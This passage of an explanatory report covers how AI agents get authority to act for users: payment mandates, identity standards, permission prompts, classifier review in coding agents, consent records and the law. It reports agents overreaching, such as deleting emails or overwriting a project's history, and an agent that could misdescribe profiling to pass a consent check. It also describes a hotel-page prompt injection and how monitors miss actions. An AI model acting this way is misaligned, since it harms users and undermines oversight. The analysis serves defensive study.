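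If the traveller will be away when the agent buys the ticket, they first sign a mandate with conditions such as "a return flight to Lisbon, arriving by the evening of 11 May, for no more than €500". Later the agent finds a flight for €480 and the airline signs the cart. Anyone handling the payment can check that the cart meets the conditions. A separate payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the traveller was present.

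OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a simpler approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025. The agent gets a payment token that works for only one seller and up to a set amount. This limits what a thief could do with the token, but the token records much less about what the customer wanted.

A signed mandate can still misstate what the user wants. The traveller typed "next month's conference", and the agent turned this into a date. If the agent misread the organiser's message and wrote 11 May instead of 21 May, the traveller may sign without noticing. South traces this problem to the way people instruct agents. Pressing a button in an ordinary program is a clear act that the program can record, but an agent has to infer what the user has authorised from a sentence, a forwarded email or a photo.

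An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Suppose a traveller wants a cheap single room, but a prompt injection on a hotel's web page tells agents to book the best suite, which costs €395. If the hotel sub-agent obeys, every check passes, because its token is genuine and current, it has permission to book one room, and the price is below the €400 limit. The token caps the loss at €400, but no improvement in cryptography would catch the attack, because the agent really has the authority it presents. A mandate that specified "single room, up to €90 a night" probably would catch it, but the traveller would have to think of that in advance.

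### NIST's identity paper and the agents it leaves out

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), consists largely of questions. Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last only for one task? How can a company give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do? If an agent combines data from several sources, may the user see the result? How can an agent prove that it has the authority for a specific action?

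Booth and colleagues are considering six existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and SPIFFE. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity that other programs can verify. This works well when one organisation controls the machines, because it can confirm which program is running where. South points out that SPIFFE is harder to use for agents that work across organisations, because an airline, for example, cannot inspect a travel company's computers.

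The project draws the same boundary. It will concentrate on agents inside companies, and the first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which is what the Lisbon agent is to the airline. Starting with companies makes sense, because they control both the agent and the systems it uses, but members of the public and small businesses will have to wait. Booth and colleagues say later phases could include public-facing and individual agents.

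The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November talk about how the feedback had shaped a planned demonstration (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NCCoE now offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites feedback on a rolling basis. It intends to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products.

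In a March filing to NIST, a subgroup of the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that the identity systems organisations have put in place do not match the detailed control that people and agents expect. Fisher mentions that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, is looking at consumer credentials that would tie an agent to its user, though this work is at an early stage.

### Identifiers, registers and privacy

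Several companies have proposed giving agents their own identifiers. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of filings to NIST, Okta, which sells login systems, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, proposes an Agent Name Service based on internet domains. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends a unique identifier for each agent, with a chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person or company. Each firm sells products related to its proposal, which helps explain why there are so many proposals. South warns that an agent could need dozens of identities if vendors do not agree on common standards.

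South describes four models, which would give the Lisbon agent quite different identities:

| Model | What the Lisbon agent would have | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced service account | An account at the travel company, with details such as its model and version | Outsiders may not recognise the account |
| Delegated user identity | An identity derived from the traveller's login | Services must support delegation |
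| Federated trust | An identity that other organisations accept under shared rules | Somebody has to write and run the rules |
| Portable identity | A globally unique identifier and its own keys | A new agent has no record that others can rely on |

The first model seems the most likely in the short term, as South predicts for companies. Federated trust would be more useful to the airline, which could check the travel company's membership without a separate agreement. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue* that GLEIF, the foundation behind the international system of company identifiers, is among the organisations working on ways to verify agents.

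A register could make these identifiers more informative by recording who runs each agent and whether anyone has withdrawn its credentials. The register's operator would have to decide how much to verify. If registration requires only a web address, almost any developer can join, but the entry proves little. If it requires company documents, an audit and an annual fee, a guesthouse owner can rely more on the entry, but a student who has written a useful travel agent may be unable to join. As a compromise, the register could require stronger proof only for risky actions. An agent might need no registration to compare fares, but might need a verified company behind it or a deposit to hold twenty rooms.

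A deposit would also show that a service does not always need to know who is behind an agent. Flanagan says more generally that an agent can prove it is allowed to perform an action without revealing who gave it permission. An airline needs the traveller's name to issue a ticket, but not to quote a fare.

Permanent identifiers would make it easier to follow people from one service to another. Flanagan worries most that companies could link the activities of a person's agents and learn far more than they do from web browsing. A list of visited airline sites suggests that someone is planning a trip, but an agent's instructions might also reveal the traveller's medical condition, their budget and that they are going to a job interview their employer does not know about.

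OpenID Connect can already partly solve this by giving each service a different identifier for the same user. The airline and the hotel then cannot match their records by identifier, though they could still match a name or a card number. The travel company could keep the link between the identifiers and disclose it only in a dispute, which would preserve accountability. The company would also hold the medical details, the budget and the date of the interview, so the traveller's privacy would depend largely on it.

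## How users give and withhold permission

Before the Lisbon agent can hold a token or a mandate, the traveller has to decide what to allow. Products let users decide in four main ways: limits set at the start, a permission prompt before each action, prompts for risky actions only, and automatic approval within limits. A permission prompt stops the agent until the user approves or refuses. Most of the evidence about these designs comes from coding agents.

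### Four permission designs

| Design | What the traveller sees | What the agent may then do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set at the start | A settings page for accounts, budget and end date | Anything inside the limits | The agent spends €400 on the wrong hotel, which is inside the limits |
| Prompt before each action | A request for every search, message and payment | One action per approval | By the fortieth request, the traveller has stopped reading |
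| Prompts for risky actions only | A request before a payment or an email | Anything the product treats as safe | The agent deletes a calendar entry, which the product treats as safe |
| Automatic approval within limits | Usually nothing, sometimes a note that something was blocked | Whatever a second model approves | The second model reads "sort out the hotel" as permission to cancel a booking |

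OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox restricts what the agent can touch, typically to the folder the user is working in, and an approval policy controls when the agent must stop and ask. Network access is off by default. OpenAI lists three common approval policies: Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks.

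Limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but the right ones are hard to choose. A sandbox that blocks the network would also block the airline's website, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that someone has to configure each new capability. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own compromise, in which Codex can reach expected sites, cannot reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

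Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers several modes that users can switch between during a session. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes them:

- Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network requests.
- "Accept edits" mode lets the agent create, change and delete files in the working folder, but still asks about most other commands.
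- Plan mode has the agent investigate and write a plan, which the user normally approves before any editing starts.
- Auto mode has a second model, called the classifier, review actions in the user's place.
- Bypass mode skips nearly all checks, though rules that forbid particular actions still apply.

A product's permission settings can allow actions that the user would consider risky. Under "accept edits", for example, the agent can delete the only copy of a document without asking, because the document is in a permitted folder.

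Manual mode was the default until August. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and has since extended this to interactive sessions on other plans. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, so the user may never learn of the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

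OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, *Auto-review*, in which a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user. The sandbox's limits don't change. The coding tool Cursor also has a reviewing model, which is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this model can open a file before judging a command that would run that file.

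The reviewers work from different information. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to approve something, and it removes tool results because attackers hide instructions there. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up an unfamiliar booking number or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results, which give it more context but expose it to any instructions hidden in them.

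In consumer products, it can be hard to tell which design is in use. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved an action by itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It freely did things that needed approval elsewhere in ChatGPT, such as opening Gmail. (Anthropic has since announced automatic review as the default in most Claude apps, so users now at least have notice of it.)

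### How people respond to prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they consider some requests. But people also reject plans because they want a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous plan.

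Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or JavaScript, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

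*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the failure in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, with some reports falling into both groups. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often automatic approval causes one.

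Experienced users also supervise differently. In its February study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be partly right, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

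Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic called this an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the change of default may have weakened this safeguard while adding another.

Anthropic tested people's attention in a controlled coding study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

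The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which reviewers become less careful as they tire. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic sells the product that did better, so an independent replication with people working on their own code would be more convincing.

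### People who are not programmers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

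The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Total time spent |
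|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Written rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more. Before the task, participants had answered "never" to 56 of the overreaching actions they were later asked about, but they approved 24 of those.

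Yan's study does not show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious. The difference between written rules and a prompt for every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between written rules and model review did not. Assignment was not fully random because Yan added participants to the rules group later, though the original random sample gave similar results. Nobody in the study could lose real money or emails.

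Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs. A travel company that asked its customers how in control they felt would therefore learn little about whether its prompts protect them.

### How many harmful actions get through

A small calculation shows why more prompts can mean less protection. The numbers are invented. Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions, a share $h$ of them harmful. A prompt covers a harmful action with probability $q$, and the user refuses it with probability $c$. The number of harmful actions that get through is then

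$$n \cdot h \cdot (1 - q \cdot c)$$

With 1,000 actions and $h = 0.01$, ten are harmful. If the product prompts users only about risky actions, it might catch nine of the ten ($q = 0.9$). If users refuse half of those ($c = 0.5$), they stop 4.5 on average and 5.5 get through. If the product prompts users about every action ($q = 1$), they see all ten harmful ones, but users who are tired of clicking might refuse only 30% ($c = 0.3$), so seven get through. In this example, prompting only about risky actions stops more harmful actions as long as users refuse more than a third of the harmful ones they see, because $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.3$.

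Yan's results do not support the example's assumption that people refuse more when they see fewer prompts. The group with model review saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were about overreach, yet the group refused slightly less overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so the assumption could still hold over a working day with hundreds.

At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the testers would let through 8.6 of the ten harmful actions, and the classifier would let through 1.1. Requiring approval from both would hardly improve on the classifier alone, because testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed. About one of the ten harmful actions would still get through.

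These figures depend on which dangerous commands the test includes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude, trying to help, had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. On the Lisbon trip, it might treat a traveller's approval of one hotel cancellation as permission for the next.

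In tests with artificial cases, OpenAI's automatic reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only three cases. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. These counts show that automatic review saves people a lot of clicking, but they don't measure whether the approvals were right.

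Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's models in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

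A classifier seems clearly better than a person who approves prompts without reading them, and better still than no check, but it is not clearly better than a person who reads the prompts. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

A classifier also changes how people use the agent. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours on large tasks. If a user then gives the agent five times as much work, the number of harmful actions under the classifier rises from 1.1 to 5.5, the same number as in the invented example with selective prompts.

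### Better prompts, rules and ways to take permission back

One proposed remedy is a preview that shows an action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A list of the files the script would delete would be much more useful. Clear wording is not enough, however. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and participants who saw every action still approved 40% of the overreach.

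Narrower rules could reduce the number of prompts without giving the agent broad permission. OpenAI advises users to allow a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that starts with "python". For non-programmers, Yan suggests that the system look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a rule for the user to confirm. If the traveller keeps approving messages to the conference organiser, the agent could offer to send those without asking but still ask about new recipients.

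*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people decide who can access their data, so that software can make those decisions for them. This would save users more effort, but one decision may not reliably predict the next. A traveller who shares a passport number with an airline may not want to share it with a guesthouse.

Enforcing rules written in everyday language also requires software that can identify which tools they cover. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered and stopped 4% that it should have let through. An agent could therefore still have a working payment tool after a traveller had forbidden all spending.

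Yan proposes a short countdown for actions that the user can undo. The agent announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless the user cancels. This would suit booking a hotel room with free cancellation. It suits sending an email less well, because nobody can recall the message once the organiser has read it, and a countdown protects only a traveller who is looking at the screen.

Users also need to be able to change their minds. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, they could not withdraw its access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. Research prototypes do little better. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions.

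An expiry date would help users who forget to revoke permissions. If the traveller's approval of one hotel cancellation expired straight afterwards, a classifier would be less likely to misread it as permission for another. Codex uses a similarly narrow approval for actions that its reviewer has refused. The user can select a refused action and allow one retry of that exact action, which still goes through review.

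### Anumati and records of consent

All of these decisions can leave a machine-readable record. The most detailed proposal is Anumati, which Kadaboina published in April 2026 and named after a Sanskrit word for consent. It covers a different kind of permission from those above, an agent's agreement to the terms of a service it uses on someone's behalf. OAuth can establish that the Lisbon agent may call a hotel's booking service, but it cannot easily express conditions such as how long the agent may keep the hotel's data.

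Kadaboina built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. These records, which Kadaboina calls "proof of acceptance", proved that people had clicked, but not that they had understood the terms or followed them afterwards. An agent can read every clause and check the relevant ones before each action, so Anumati also calls for "proof of adherence", meaning evidence that the agent followed the terms.

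The system uses three kinds of record. The hotel's clauses in this table are invented.

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyDocument | The service | A version number, a hash of the text, and clauses that each permit, forbid or require something | Clause 1 forbids holding two rooms for one guest. Clause 2 requires a date of birth for the member rate |
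| ConsentRecord | The agent, before it first uses the service | For every clause, whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it | The agent accepts clause 1 and disputes clause 2 |
| AdherenceEvent | The agent, before each action | The clause it checked, its decision (permit, deny or escalate) and its reasons | The agent declines to hold a second room and cites clause 1 |

The agent must respond to every clause. If it disputes one, the service blocks only the functions that clause governs. Here the agent could still book a room at the ordinary price, but not at the member rate.

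Each new record points to the previous one, so an investigator can trace the full history. Because the consent record includes the policy's hash, the hotel could not rewrite clause 1 and claim the agent had agreed to the new version. Records can also carry digital signatures, but the hotel and the agent's operator could work together to falsify the history and re-sign it, so Kadaboina offers the option of storing hashes in an outside ledger.

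Three events require the agent to consent again:

- The service publishes a new policy.
- The agent's model, tools or settings change.
- The agent starts to act for a different person.

The second trigger, a change to the agent, is the most original. A new model might interpret "guest data" differently from the one that accepted the terms, even if the agent has the same name. But this trigger may apply too often, since even a small edit to the agent's instructions counts as a change. A new policy can also cause trouble, because the agent may have to stop if the hotel updates its terms halfway through a booking. Kadaboina leaves open whether there should be a grace period for unfinished tasks.

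Kadaboina has tested Anumati's software but reports no test with users. A model checker checked a limited set of cases, including up to three policy versions, and found no violation of nine required properties, one of which is that no service call happens without consent. The code comes with 35 unit tests. On a laptop, checking a chain of five consent records took about 0.1 milliseconds, excluding network delays and signature checks. In a demonstration with two agents, a marketing agent accepted a data service's terms, then refused its own request to use the data for profiling individuals and went ahead with a statistical analysis.

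The demonstration worked because the agent stated its purpose honestly. An agent that labelled profiling as "statistical analysis" might have passed, and Kadaboina leaves such deception to later work. The service also cannot verify the agent's own reports of whether it understood a clause or whether its model has changed. "Proof of adherence" therefore seems too strong a name, because the records prove only what the agent wrote about its decision, which may differ from what it did. Kadaboina argues that false records would at least make bad faith easier to establish than it is today, when there is no record.

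A service can get firmer control in what Kadaboina calls delegated mode, where the service decides and the agent must wait for a permit. The hotel could then count the rooms itself and refuse the second one. The protection would come from the hotel's own check, and the agent's stated reasons would matter mainly to an auditor.

Anumati's records identify the traveller the agent acts for, but the traveller need not see or approve the hotel's terms. It would take a user study to find out whether the traveller would read or understand the resulting audit trail.

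Similar records could cover the traveller's own approvals, with the text of each prompt, the rule that triggered it and the answer. They would help to settle whether the traveller approved a particular payment, but would be less useful for establishing whether the traveller had thought about it. In Yan's study, a perfect log would have shown that users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the group with written rules. Logging how long each prompt stayed on the screen would give an investigator some idea of whether anyone had read it.

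## What the law requires when an agent acts on consent

When a traveller approves a booking, the approval only allows the agent to act for that traveller. The agent may also need permission from the people whose personal data it handles, such as a colleague, and from the owners of the services it accesses, such as a hotel. The traveller generally cannot consent for them. Contract law governs whether the traveller authorised a purchase, and data protection law governs whether a company may use someone's information. A website's terms of use and laws against hacking govern who may access the site.

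| Step on the Lisbon trip | The traveller | People whose data the agent handles | The service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for the dates | Agreed by connecting the account | Colleagues and the organiser wrote the messages, and nobody asked them | The email provider agreed through its login screen |
| Read the calendar | Agreed by connecting it | The medical appointment is the traveller's own health data | The calendar provider agreed in the same way |
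| Compare hotels | Implied by the request | Usually nobody | A hotel's site may forbid automated visitors |
| Buy the flight | Agreed, up to €900 for the trip | The traveller's name and date of birth go to the airline | The airline's terms may forbid agents |
| Email the organiser | Unclear from "book me a trip" | The message could mention a colleague | The email provider's terms apply |

### Consent under the GDPR

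Consent is one of six legal grounds the GDPR recognises for using personal data. A travel company would normally rely on its contract with the traveller for the data it needs to make a booking. It is more likely to need consent for extras, such as remembering the traveller's habits. It would probably need explicit consent to use information about the medical appointment, because the GDPR protects health data more strictly.

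Consent must be specific, informed and freely given. The person must express it through a clear act and be able to withdraw it later. Suppose the traveller types, "You have my inbox and calendar. Sort out everything for Lisbon."

**Specific** consent relates to a stated purpose. "Everything for Lisbon" states a goal and leaves the agent to work out what it needs. The instruction clearly covers finding the organiser's message, but it is much less clear whether it covers reading old hotel receipts to estimate what the traveller can afford. The French data protection authority, CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council, CIANum, examined this problem in July in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). They point out that agents are built for many tasks in many fields, so it is hard to define what data use a person has agreed to. A company can reduce the problem by asking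 for separate consent for the trip, the agent's long-term memory and the training of future models.

**Informed** consent requires the person to know beforehand who will use their data and why. But an agent often decides to call an outside service the user never mentioned. CIANum and CNIL want users to be able to see, for each task, which data the agent used, which other agents and services took part, and in what order. Such a record would help a user complain, but they would get it too late for their original consent to be informed. A company whose agent books travel could describe the kinds of recipient at the start ("airlines, hotels, payment firms") and ask again before sending data to any other kind.

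**Freely given** consent is consent the person could have refused without losing out. The traveller typed the instruction voluntarily, so the problem is mostly with the agent's settings. If the agent works only with access to the whole inbox, or only if the company may train its models on the messages, the traveller has little real choice. An employee whose boss expects staff to book through the agent has even less. CIANum and CNIL recommend letting users choose which data the agent can access. Here, the traveller might share only messages from the organiser.

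Consent must be **revocable**, and as easy to withdraw as it was to give. The traveller gave it in one sentence, so typing "stop" should be enough, but in practice it may not be. CIANum and CNIL cite an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely. Data can also remain after the agent stops running. If several agents each keep their own memory, a user who deletes a sensitive file cannot easily check that every copy is gone. The note therefore recommends a stop button, separate memories for separate agents, and stored information that expires automatically.

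An open-ended instruction is therefore fairly good evidence that the traveller wanted the agent to book a trip, but it is weak consent to the use of personal data. The company could rely on the contract instead, but that ground covers only the data it needs to perform the contract. Few companies could show that they needed the whole inbox to find one date.

### People who gave no instruction

The colleagues whose data is in the inbox are in a worse position. The GDPR does not apply to purely private activities, so a traveller on a personal trip has no duties to them under it. That exemption does not cover the travel company.

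The company could hardly ask everyone who has ever emailed the traveller for consent. It would probably rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires it to weigh its own purpose against the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object, but only if they know the company has used their data. Legitimate interests would also not be enough for some messages. If a colleague wrote, "I'm starting chemotherapy, so I can't come to Lisbon", the company would need one of the GDPR's special justifications for using health data, and none of them obviously fits.

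CIANum and CNIL describe a similar case, in which a user connects email, a calendar and shared documents, and the agent reads everything available, including information it does not need. The agent may then store that information or pass it to another service. A person who wants the information corrected or erased may not know which agent collected it, where it went or which company to ask.

The most practical remedy is to keep the agent from seeing the data. The travel company could build a search tool that returns only messages from the conference's address. The agent would then find the date without opening the colleague's message, and the company would not have to justify processing health data.

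### What the regulators expect

The Spanish, British and French regulators treat agents as subject to existing data protection law. They differ mainly in how much instruction they give on applying it.

The most practical text is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It explains how to manage the features that agents add to a company's use of data. According to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), adding an agent to an existing service will often change the data processing enough that the company must reassess its compliance. For example, a travel company with approval for a booking website could not simply reuse that paperwork after adding an agent.

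The company must also work out who is responsible for each flow of data. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that these roles must be analysed specifically when an agent uses other companies' services, and that the controller must design and document the data flows. This is feasible for an agent limited to three approved airlines but very difficult for one that can open any website. According to a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, the AEPD recommends measures that include lists of permitted services, strict limits on how long the agent remembers things, and control over its degree of autonomy. A company that adopted these measures would have far fewer flows to document.

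The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* quotes William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, who expects personal agents to pay for goods and book flights. The ICO says a company cannot blame its agent for a mistake. Organisations "remain responsible for using personal information in an appropriate fashion", it writes in a passage reproduced in NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* calls data protection compliance a minimum threshold for every developer and deployer.

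In its 8 October statement, *ICO secures changes from leading AI developers as scrutiny extends to AI agents*, the ICO announced enquiries to developers and a call for evidence. It also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Linkomies in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*. A code should give companies firmer guidance than a report that explores possible futures.

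The French note is the most tentative. As Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* points out, it sets no definitive expectations and announces no forthcoming guidance. CIANum and CNIL suggest that the EU's joint board of data protection authorities could write recommendations for people who build or deploy agents. Until it does, a company operating in both Spain and France would be sensible to follow the Spanish measures because they are more detailed.

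### When a purchase binds the user

Suppose the agent buys a plane ticket while the traveller is asleep. Contracts usually depend on two parties agreeing, but no human on either side has looked at this one.

US law dealt with that objection more than twenty years ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". The Lisbon agent fits this definition, although the drafters were thinking of automated ordering systems. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

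Users are probably bound in most cases even without their awareness, as Kadaboina concludes from section 14, but that section alone does not establish this. It removes only the objection that nobody reviewed the contract. The airline must still show under section 9 that the purchase counts as the traveller's act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 makes this condition explicit, protecting a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

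Attributing an agent's actions to a person is usually easy. According to the official commentary on UETA, people who use a tool are responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. A purchase is therefore the traveller's if they connected a card and asked for a flight, but probably not if a thief took over the agent. The commentary also notes that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and it leaves courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

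An electronic agent is not an agent in the older legal sense. A human travel agent who overspends can be personally liable to the airline for claiming authority that the customer never gave. Software has no money and nobody can sue it, so any loss falls on the traveller, the airline or one of the companies behind the agent.

Other countries reach similar results by different routes:

- A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts between businesses in different countries prevents a party from escaping a contract merely because no human reviewed the automated messages that formed it. Singapore has a similar rule in its own legislation, and several Canadian provinces have rules on "electronic agents".
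- EU law requires member states to allow electronic contracts but leaves most questions about their formation to national law.
- English courts apply ordinary contract principles, under which a business that sets up an automated system is generally bound by what the system agrees to.
- The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, from 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

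### When the agent makes a mistake

UETA lets individuals cancel some transactions made in error, but it probably would not help the traveller. If a person types "11 tickets" instead of "1" into a seller's automated system, and the system offers no chance to correct the error, the person can cancel by acting promptly and returning what they received. This provision covers errors that an individual makes, but if the traveller's own agent buys a ticket for 11 May when the conference starts on the 21st, the official commentary treats that as a system error, which falls under the general law of mistake.

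A buyer can usually escape a contract because of a one-sided mistake only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. If an agent mistakenly makes an ordinary booking for 11 May, the airline has no reason to suspect an error, so the traveller is likely to be bound. The traveller would have a much better case if the agent had bought forty tickets in the same name.

Deciding whose knowledge counts is harder when software acts on both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. It considered what the programmer knew and believed at the time, because the program would do only what the programmer had written it to do. That test suits fixed programs, but nobody who built the Lisbon agent had a view about this flight, so a court would need to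 consider something else, perhaps what the traveller asked for.

Under the 2024 model law, the seller may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This test does not depend on what the program's author was thinking. It would cover the forty tickets but not the wrong date. It also gives the traveller a reason to use a signed purchase mandate. A spending limit that only the agent knows about does not put the airline on notice, but an airline that accepted a mandate for "arrival by 20 May" and sold a ticket for the 25th could hardly deny knowing that the traveller did not expect that date.

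If the traveller is bound to the airline, they may still be able to recover the money from the travel company or the AI laboratory. CIANum and CNIL cite mistaken purchases and misdirected emails as cases where it is hard to find the source of the fault and therefore to establish who is liable. In 2025 the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, which leaves France with its ordinary rules on contracts, fault and damage caused by things in a person's care, and the EU's revised product liability directive.

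The EU's product liability directive now covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wasted airfare alone. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not apply to flights or to hotel rooms for fixed dates. A traveller with a ruined booking therefore probably has their best claim under the contract with the travel company, whose terms may try to limit what it owes. A trace showing whether the model misread the date or the organiser wrote it wrongly would make that claim much easier to settle.

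### Websites that refuse agents

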